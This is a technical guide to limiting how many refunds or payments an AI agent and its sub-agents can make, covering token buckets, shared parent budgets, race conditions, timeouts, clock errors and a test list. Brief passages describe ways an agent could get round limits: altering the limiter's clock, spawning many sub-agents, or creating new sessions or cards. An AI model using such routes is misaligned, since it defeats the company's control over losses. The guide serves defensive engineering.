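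Bucket4j, a Java library, supports several limits on one bucket, and its documentation advises developers to consider whether short bursts could harm their application. One example combines a "business-limit" of 1,000 actions per minute with a "burst-protection" limit of 100 per second, each with a capacity equal to its full allowance. The burst-protection limit reduces the maximum number of actions in one second from about 1,017 to 200, but it doesn't reduce the maximum over periods longer than about 11 seconds. The example still allows up to 2,000 actions in a minute because its business limit uses b = L and r = L/W.

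For buckets and caps, an agent can reach the combined total, to within one action. With sliding windows, the smallest separate bound can be higher than the agent can actually reach. Suppose two exact logs limit an agent to 100 refunds in any 24 hours and 5 in any hour. Over 25 hours, the separate bounds are 200 and 125. But any 25 hours consist of 24 hours, with at most 100 refunds, and one more hour, with at most 5, so the agent can't exceed 105. Le Boudec and Thiran show in general how to tighten a bound by splitting a period into shorter ones.

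### Check every limit before charging any

The rule for two buckets, to check both before taking a token from either, applies to any number of limits:

```
update every limit to the current time
if every limit has room for the refund:
    charge every limit
    admit the refund
else:
    charge none of them
    refuse or delay the refund
```

Suppose it instead charged the lifetime cap first, then the large bucket and then the small one, and stopped at the first refusal. An agent stuck in a loop at four requests a second would use up the 38 places in the large bucket in about ten seconds, even though the small bucket allowed only five refunds. Every attempt would also take a place from the cap, even if a bucket then refused it, so all 500 places would be gone in about two minutes. The company would have paid out only $250, but the agent could issue no more refunds until someone renewed the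 cap.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting* suggests thinking of several buckets as filters that traffic passes through one after another. That works if excess packets wait, because each packet eventually uses the tokens that the first bucket deducted for it. But if a later bucket refuses an agent's action, such as issuing a refund, the first bucket has already deducted tokens for an action that never happens.

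Taking tokens first and returning them after a refusal works poorly, because another customer's request may arrive in between and be refused because the bucket is empty. Returning tokens makes more sense when an admitted action later fails. Bucket4j's example takes 50 cents from a wallet to buy a drink and returns them if the machine has none. When the action is issuing a refund, the limiter should return the tokens only if there is proof that no money was sent, which a timeout does not provide.

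### Step 5: Choose the limiter by need

Buckets have the most adjustable settings, but they aren't always the best choice.

| Need | Suitable limiter | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A strict total over any period of a set length, with the whole allowance available at once | Exact log | A fault can use the allowance in seconds |
| Separate control over bursts and the long-run rate | Bucket | A strict daily total requires a lower long-run rate |
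| The smallest loss in the first hour, for work that can wait | Queue | Customers wait, and staff have to cancel the backlog after a fault |
| A fixed maximum loss, however long a fault lasts | Lifetime cap | Someone has to renew it |
| No harm from even a single action | Ban or human approval | The agent can't do this work alone |

An exact log can fit a regular daily pattern more tightly than a bucket. If the sample day repeats exactly, no 24-hour period contains more than 50 refunds, so a log with a limit of 50 refuses none of them. To do the same, a bucket has to allow about 90 in 24 hours, because it needs both a large burst size and enough refill to keep up with demand.

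The log handles changes in timing worse than the bucket does. Suppose the next day's batch of 30 comes at 13:00 instead of 14:00. The log still counts the previous day's batch, so it is at its limit and refuses all 30. The bucket with b = 38 and r = 2.5 refuses only two. With a limit of 80, the log would admit everything on both days, but a fault could then pay out 80 refunds, or $4,000, within minutes.

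A queue that releases one refund every 24 minutes has the same long-run rate as that bucket and lets out at most three in an hour, but on the sample day the last customer from the 14:00 batch gets the money at 04:36 the next morning. Whether this delay matters depends on the work. In *Scaling your API with rate limiters*, Stripe engineer Tarjan considers rate limits appropriate when users can change the pace of their requests without affecting the outcome. Stripe found that its customers could nearly always do this, but after studying its traffic it added an allowance for short bursts during events such as flash sales. Most refunds can also wait a few hours, but a payment that releases an ambulance or a hotel room can't wait that long.

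A lifetime cap suits a task with a known end. If an agent has to settle 200 claims from a product recall, a cap of 200 covers the work exactly and needs no refill.

### The cost of false refusals

A tighter limit reduces the loss from a fault but refuses more legitimate refunds. The bucket with b = 20 and r = 80 a day, which did well in the comparison of worst-case totals, would have refused 14 of the 50 refunds on the sample day. Its level at 14:00 would have been 3.3, leaving room for only 16 of the 30 refunds requested then.

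Suppose such a day comes once a week and each refusal costs $10 in staff time and lost goodwill. The 728 refusals a year would cost $7,280. The smaller bucket reduces the loss in the worst hour by 17 refunds, or $850, compared with the bucket with b = 38. If staff stop every fault within an hour, the smaller bucket pays for itself only if at least nine faults occur a year. A company with one fault a year should choose the larger bucket, unless a single loss of $2,000 would be a serious problem.

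Frequent false refusals also make the limit less useful as an alarm. Under Parity's proposal, well-calibrated caps should almost never trigger in normal operation, so a triggered cap is a reason to investigate. If the limiter refuses legitimate refunds every Tuesday, staff will learn to raise the limit without investigating.

Tarjan recommends a trial run in which the limiter records what it would block but blocks nothing. A few weeks would show the refund company how many honest customers each setting affects. The new limit offers no protection during the trial, so the company should keep an existing limit or a lifetime cap in force. Tarjan also advises building a switch to turn off a limiter that blocks traffic by mistake. For refunds, a one-time extra allowance is safer, because switching off the limiter removes the bound on losses.

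A trial can also reveal errors in the settings. Chainlink warns that a wrong setting can halt transfers or let through more than the operator intended, and advises operators to verify the units. If someone enters a refill rate of 2.5 an hour as 2.5 a second, the bucket allows about 216,000 refunds a day. No honest customer would notice the mistake, so the operator should recalculate b + rH from the values the software actually uses.

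### When normal work exceeds the tolerated total

Sometimes no bucket can allow every request in the log and also stay within the tolerated total. For example, if the company can accept only 80 refunds in 24 hours, no bucket works for the sample day, because one that refuses nothing has to allow about 90.

Intervening faster is often the best remedy because it reduces the loss without affecting customers. Adding a second check every evening cuts H to 12 hours, and the bucket with b = 38 and r = 2.5 allows 68 refunds in that time.

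The company can also let some customers wait. A bucket with b = 20 and r = 2.5 allows up to 80 payments in 24 hours. If the company delays the excess payments instead of refusing them, the agent makes 12 of the 30 payments in the 14:00 batch immediately and the last of the remaining 18 at 21:00.

Another option is to handle rare bursts outside the agent's normal limit. When a truck is lost, a clerk can approve a separate allowance for the orders on that truck, valid until the evening. The normal bucket then needs room only for ordinary claims. The allowance adds to the total, but a fraudster can't use it without a clerk's approval and an order from the right truck.

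If none of this is practical, the company has to either tolerate a larger loss or have the agent do less work. Whoever is responsible for the money should make that choice explicitly. Otherwise an engineer may make it for them by raising b in response to complaints.

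## Enforcing and testing limits when many agents act at once

The bucket with b = 38 and r = 2.5 an hour keeps one refund agent under 100 refunds a day, but agents can start other agents. Suppose this one splits a backlog of claims among 50 sub-agents, and the software gives each a bucket with the same settings. Even if every sub-agent stays within its limit, together they can issue 50 × 38 = 1,900 refunds at once, worth $95,000, and 4,900 in 24 hours, worth $245,000.

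The total follows from adding up the separate bounds. In any stretch of length T, sub-agent i issues at most bᵢ + rᵢT refunds, so all of them together issue at most

Σbᵢ + TΣrᵢ.

*An Introduction to Network Calculus* (Le Boudec, 2019) states this aggregation property for arrival curves of any shape, so the property also applies to the other limiters.

The sum is a worst case, reached only if every sub-agent uses its burst at the same moment. But the sub-agents run on the same model with the same instructions, so a message that fools one will probably fool the other 49.

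### Charging a shared parent

Dividing one bucket into 50 equal parts would keep the total down, but each part would hold only 0.76 tokens, so no sub-agent could ever issue a refund.

A shared parent bucket avoids this. The limiter treats the sub-agent's own bucket and the parent's as stacked limits, so every refund needs room in both. With b = 38 and r = 2.5 an hour for the parent, the company's maximum is again 98 refunds in 24 hours, however many sub-agents there are.

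The smaller buckets are still useful because they keep one sub-agent from taking everything. *Token Budgets* describes a trial in which four sub-agents drew on one pool of $0.05, first come, first served. They stayed within the limit, spending $0.04 in total, but got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. If each refund sub-agent has its own bucket with b = 5, one that gets stuck in a loop can take only 5 of the parent's 38 tokens at once.

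Sub-agents may start sub-agents of their own, so each charge has to count against every agent above the one that acts. *Agent libOS* applies each charge to the acting process and all its ancestors. Stripe offers a two-level version for payment cards, in which a cardholder's spending limits apply across all of that person's cards.

### Dividing a budget in advance

A parent can also hand out fixed shares before the work starts. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, require that the shares of all sub-agents never add up to more than the parent's budget. Their three methods are equal shares, shares that the sub-agents request and a coordinator approves, and shares in proportion to the expected work:

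share of sub-agent j = (wⱼ / Σwₖ) × (budget − reserve),

where wⱼ is the estimated size of its task. They suggest a reserve of 10–15% for coordination and surprises. Whatever a sub-agent has not used when it finishes goes back into a common pool.

For example, suppose the refund agent has a lifetime cap of 100 refunds for a product recall and keeps 10 in reserve. Three sub-agents with tasks in the ratio 4:3:2 get 40, 30 and 20. If the first finishes after 25 refunds, its unused 15 go to the reserve, which then has 25 for any sub-agent that runs short.

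This method suits a task with a known end better than an agent that runs indefinitely. To split a bucket, the parent would have to divide both the burst size and the refill rate, and a small share of either can leave a sub-agent waiting for hours.

Ye and Tan tested their rule with three agents, a researcher, an analyzer and a reporter, that shared at most 100,000 tokens. In 50 trials, the agents' shares never added up to more than the parent's budget. But in one trial an agent used 56,000 tokens against a share of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the number of tokens a model call uses is known only when the call ends. The reported "zero violations" therefore refers only to the shares the parent assigned, not to the tokens the agents used.

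They also cite a case in which two of four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. A limit on hourly spending might well have allowed this, since the cost averaged less than $180 an hour, but a fixed limit on total spending for the task would have stopped it.

### The check-then-act race

A shared counter can fail even when its formula is correct. Suppose the parent bucket has one token left and two sub-agents request a refund at almost the same time:

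1. The program handling sub-agent A's request reads the bucket and finds one token.
2. Before it writes anything, the program handling B's request also reads the bucket and finds one token.
3. A's program stores a balance of zero and issues the refund.
4. B's program stores a balance of zero and issues another refund.

The company has paid twice for one token, and the stored balance of zero looks correct. Programmers call this a check-then-act race.

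The damage grows quickly with more sub-agents. If 50 programs read a full bucket of 38 tokens at the same moment, each stores 37, so 50 refunds use up only one token. If this happens 38 times, 1,900 refunds get through, as many as 50 separate buckets would allow.

Many databases can subtract a token in one step, which prevents lost subtractions. But if programs check for a token in a separate step, up to 50 of them can find one token left before any of them subtracts it. The total can then reach 37 + 50 = 87 refunds instead of 38.

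The cure is to make the check and the charge one indivisible operation, for example with a lock that only one program can hold at a time:

```
lock the bucket
    update the level to the current time
    if level + 1 <= b:
        level = level + 1
        admitted = true
    else:
        admitted = false
unlock the bucket
if admitted:
    issue the refund
```

The limiter has to count a refund against the bucket before the sub-agent issues it. The lock should cover only this arithmetic, because holding it while the payment service responds would make every sub-agent wait for the slowest payment. If a refund has to pass several buckets, one lock should cover them all.

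A lock works only if every program can reach the same counter. Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that when a network failure splits the agents into groups that cannot communicate, two groups allowed to spend the same unit may both spend it, and neither can find out in time. Each group can safely continue only with a share it received before the failure. Two data centers with 19 tokens each stay within a limit of 38, whereas two copies of the full bucket allow 76. A group without a share must refuse refunds until the connection returns.

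### A catalog of overruns and a test of the race

Races like this occur in real agent software. *Token Budgets*, a June 2026 study by Sajjad Khan, documents 63 confirmed budget overruns from 21 open-source projects. The reports date from 2023 to April 2026, and the largest loss was about $2,150.

Khan chose GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway costs. Khan searched their public issue trackers for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidates and kept 110. These are the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

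Khan and a second rater independently labeled the entries as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, statements by maintainers or feature requests. They agreed on 89% of the entries, for a kappa of 0.84 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed much less about causes, with a kappa of 0.44, so the counts of 27 entries for retry loops and 11 for delegation to several agents at once are rough.

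The catalog shows that overruns recur in unrelated projects, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. Khan selected projects partly because they had such reports, and nobody knows how many agent runs had no overruns. The catalog also contains no closed commercial products. Khan found likely cases in 12 of 20 popular projects in a separate sample, chosen without using budget keywords, but this counts projects rather than runs.

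Khan also reproduced the race in a small experiment. A parent agent started three sub-agents at once, and each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. A call normally cost 23 thousandths of a cent, the unit used in the table, and the versions that reserved money before a call set aside 31.

| Version | Cap | Calls admitted | Spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
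| Shared counter with a lock and reservations, in Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares, in Rust | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations, in Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The study's abstract reports three disciplined versions, but its full results include four. The fourth had a low cost because it used a much shorter prompt.

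The unguarded version exceeded the cap in all 30 runs because each sub-agent checked the counter before its call and recorded its usage only afterward, so all three found the full budget available. Because the runs were nearly identical by design, this result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate how often a real system would fail. The same faulty code would have passed with a cap of 69 or more.

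The safe versions refused useful work. Two calls at 23 each would have fit under the cap of 60, but the first call's reservation of 31 left only 29, too little for the second reservation. The limiter could have admitted the second call if the sub-agent had waited for the first to end. Separate shares of 20 were too small for even one reservation.

Khan's main proposal is to have the compiler stop a program from giving out the same budget twice. In Rust, a programming language, a budget can be a value that the program may hand over but not copy, so code that gives the same budget to two sub-agents doesn't compile. A correctly locked Python counter kept to the cap just as well, but the Rust version helps when a developer forgets the lock.

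### Reserve and settle

Those reservations are half of a method for actions whose cost is unknown in advance. The limiter sets aside the largest possible cost before the action and corrects it to the actual cost afterward. *Agent libOS* does this in five steps:

1. The system works out exactly what the agent wants to do, to which resource, and the most it could use.
2. In a single database transaction, it checks permissions again, reserves that maximum and records the intended action.
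3. It checks once more that nothing relevant has changed, then sends the request.
4. It classifies the outcome as done, failed or unknown.
5. It settles the reservation against the usage it observed.

Suppose a refund can be any amount up to $200. The limiter reserves $200, the agent pays out $120, and the limiter releases the remaining $80. A check that reserves nothing would not be enough, because several sub-agents could pass it before any of them paid.

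Large reservations leave part of the limit unused. Under a cap of $5,000, 25 sub-agents that each reserve $200 use up the whole cap, even if each refund is only $50 and the total is $1,250. In Khan's tests of model calls, the simplest estimates averaged about six times the actual cost. One agent with a cap of $0.05 completed 22 tasks and had 18 refused, although it had spent only about $0.04. Better estimates and quick settlement both reduce the unused amount.

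For refunds of exactly $50, the reservation always equals the cost. The method still matters because a payment may end without a clear result.

### When it is unclear whether a refund happened

Zhu and Wang describe how a timeout can break a budget that a parent divided correctly. A parent may make two payments and gives one each to workers A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the response gets lost.
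3. The controlling program times out, assumes that A failed and returns A's unit to the parent.
4. B receives that unit and makes a second payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have made three payments with permission for two. A longer timeout does not solve this, because the controlling program still can't tell a failed request from one whose response is late. An idempotency key doesn't help either, because B's second payment is a new payment with a different key, and the payment service won't reject it as a duplicate.

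The unit should therefore stay charged until the outcome is known. *Agent libOS* releases a reservation only if it can confirm that the request was never sent. If the outcome remains unknown, it charges the maximum, and it never treats a timeout or a crashed process as proof that nothing happened.

Zhu and Wang keep track of every unit with a balance that must always hold:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

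"In transit" units are moving between agents, and "quarantined" units belong to requests that may have gone through. If nobody can ever determine whether a request went through, an administrator can mark its unit as forfeited, but no one can use that unit again.

Zhu and Wang also prescribe the order of the steps. The software records the reservation, marks the request as possibly sent, and only then sends it. If it crashes just before sending, the counter includes a payment that never happened, which reduces the remaining capacity but loses no money. If the software sent the request first, a crash could leave a payment missing from the counter. They tested a prototype by killing its processes at chosen points and found no overspending. A version that returned units after a timeout failed, as they predicted. The tests used no real payment service, and their formal models had only two units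 and two actors.

A bucket that refills complicates late corrections. Suppose 38 refund requests time out at 09:00 on Monday and the limiter rightly leaves them charged. By 00:12 on Tuesday, refill has replaced those 38 tokens. At 09:00 on Tuesday the agent issues 38 real refunds, and a minute later staff find that Monday's requests all failed. If the limiter now returns 38 tokens, the agent can issue 38 more refunds, for a total of 76 within minutes.

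Part of Monday's charge had already come back through the normal refill. A safe rule is to return

max(0, unused amount − r × time since the reservation).

At 2.5 refunds an hour, the charge for one refund drains in 24 minutes, after which there is nothing to return. The rule can be stricter than necessary when many reservations are open at once. Charges against a lifetime cap never drain, so they should be returned in full.

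Payments that go through late cause a similar excess. If a system delays actions by up to Δ, a bucket that limits bursts to b on entry guarantees only a limit of b + rΔ on exit, a standard result that Jiang reviews. With delays of up to 24 hours, the refund agent's possible burst grows from 38 to 98. An expiry time on each request prevents this if the payment service rejects expired requests.

### Delayed counts

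Some limiters learn of each action late, as with the lag of up to 30 seconds in Stripe's card limits. During the lag, an agent can keep spending after it has reached the limit. The excess is at most

action rate × delay.

An agent that makes four $50 purchases a second reaches a $500 card limit in 2.5 seconds. In the next 30 seconds it can make 120 more purchases, worth $6,000, if the company's balance covers them. Fifty such agents on the same card could overspend by $300,000. These figures exclude the double allowance around midnight UTC.

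The easiest remedy is usually to lower the rate. Suppose all purchases first pass through the company's own bucket, which has b = 5, refills at one a minute and counts without delay. The excess then falls to at most 5 purchases, or $250. The company can also subtract the expected excess from the limit it sets with Stripe.

Neither remedy covers charges added after a purchase. Stripe warns that merchants can post tips and fees later, which may push spending over the limit. An operator who needs a firm maximum should add a margin for such extras when counting each purchase, then correct the count when the final amount is known.

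### Restarts, clocks and new identities

Saving the limiter's state once a minute doesn't fully protect it from a restart, because a fast agent could use up a whole bucket between two saves. The limiter should write each charge to disk before it issues the refund.

After a restart, *Agent libOS* tries to find out what happened to unfinished requests, if the provider offers a way to look them up, before it clears stale reservations. It doesn't resend the requests.

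Similarly, restoring an agent from a snapshot that includes the counter gives back allowance the agent has already used. When *Agent libOS* starts a copy from a snapshot, it avoids this by reserving the copy's budget from what the parent currently has left. Refund counts should likewise be stored where staff can't roll them back along with the agent.

Clock errors can create an allowance as well. If a server's clock jumps forward by 24 hours, the fitted bucket fills up and permits 38 extra refunds, and an exact log with a limit of 100 permits 100. A lifetime cap is unaffected. A jump backward can make the elapsed time negative, which removes tokens from a simple bucket. Replacing negative values with zero is only half a fix, because a clock that moves back an hour and then forward again would earn that hour's refill twice. The limiter should also never move its stored time backward:

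```
elapsed = max(0, now - last)
last = max(last, now)
tokens = min(b, tokens + r * elapsed)
```

If the clock jumps backward, this code adds no tokens until the clock catches up. Servers that share a bucket should all read the time from the database, since their own clocks may differ. An agent that can change the limiter's clock can refill its own bucket, so the limiter should run on a machine the agent cannot control.

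The easiest way around a limit is to use a new identity, such as a new session. Stripe applies a card's limits across the cards it replaces, so replacing a card doesn't reset the allowance. But each additional card has its own default limit of $500 a day, so an agent that can create cards could create 20 and spend $10,000 a day, unless the company also sets a limit for the cardholder.

The outermost limit should use a key that the agent can't create, such as the company's own account. The company can also limit how many sessions, cards or sub-agents an agent may create.

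### A test list

The company can run the following tests against a fake payment service that records every refund and moves no money. The expected results assume a shared parent bucket that starts full, with b = 38 and r = 2.5 an hour. If the sub-agents also have their own buckets, the tests need enough sub-agents to reach the parent's limit. An adjustable clock lets the company run the tests without waiting a full day.

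1. A greedy client requests a refund four times a second for 24 hours. It should get 97 or 98 refunds. Many more would mean that the limit is too loose or that nothing enforces it, as when an application ignores Microsoft's cap on tool calls. Many fewer would mean that the limiter turns away honest customers.
2. Starting again with a full bucket, the client sends 100 requests at 23:59 and another 100 at 00:01, then keeps retrying for a full day. The first two bursts should produce 38 refunds in total. If they produce 76, something resets at midnight. The retries afterward expose a two-counter estimate.
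3. Fifty calls start at the same instant, and the fake service waits ten seconds before it answers each one. Exactly 38 should succeed. The long wait leaves more time for a race if the limiter records charges only after payment. A race between reading and writing the counter may last less than a millisecond, so the test needs many repetitions.
4. A tester kills the limiter just before it records a charge, just after it records one, and just after the payment request goes out. After each restart, the limiter should have charged for at least as many refunds as the fake service has paid. The tester should then repeat this with a lost response, a restored snapshot and a clock that jumps in each direction.
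5. The agent starts 50 sub-agents, some of which start sub-agents of their own, and all of them request refunds under new session names. Together they should get 38 refunds at once, not 1,900.
6. After every test, and regularly in normal operation, a program checks the refund log for the highest count in any window and compares it with A(T). The log should come from the payment service and include every agent, because a limiter with a race may have lost some of its own charges.

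For a limit of the form "at most 100 in any 24 hours", the last test needs only one comparison per refund. Jiang proves that a log meets such a limit exactly when each entry comes at least 24 hours after the one 100 places earlier:

```
for n from 101 to the number of refunds:
    if time[n] - time[n - 100] < 24 hours:
        report a violation
```

This version counts only one end of the 24-hour window. If both ends count, the gap has to be longer than 24 hours.

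For a bucket, the program can run the log through the same leaky-bucket calculation that found the burst size for normal work. If the level never exceeds 38, the log stays within b + rT for every length of time T. The program should use the times when the limiter admitted the refunds, matched to the payments by reference number, because late payments can exceed the bound even when the limiter works correctly. A second run with the payment times shows how much money left in the worst hour.
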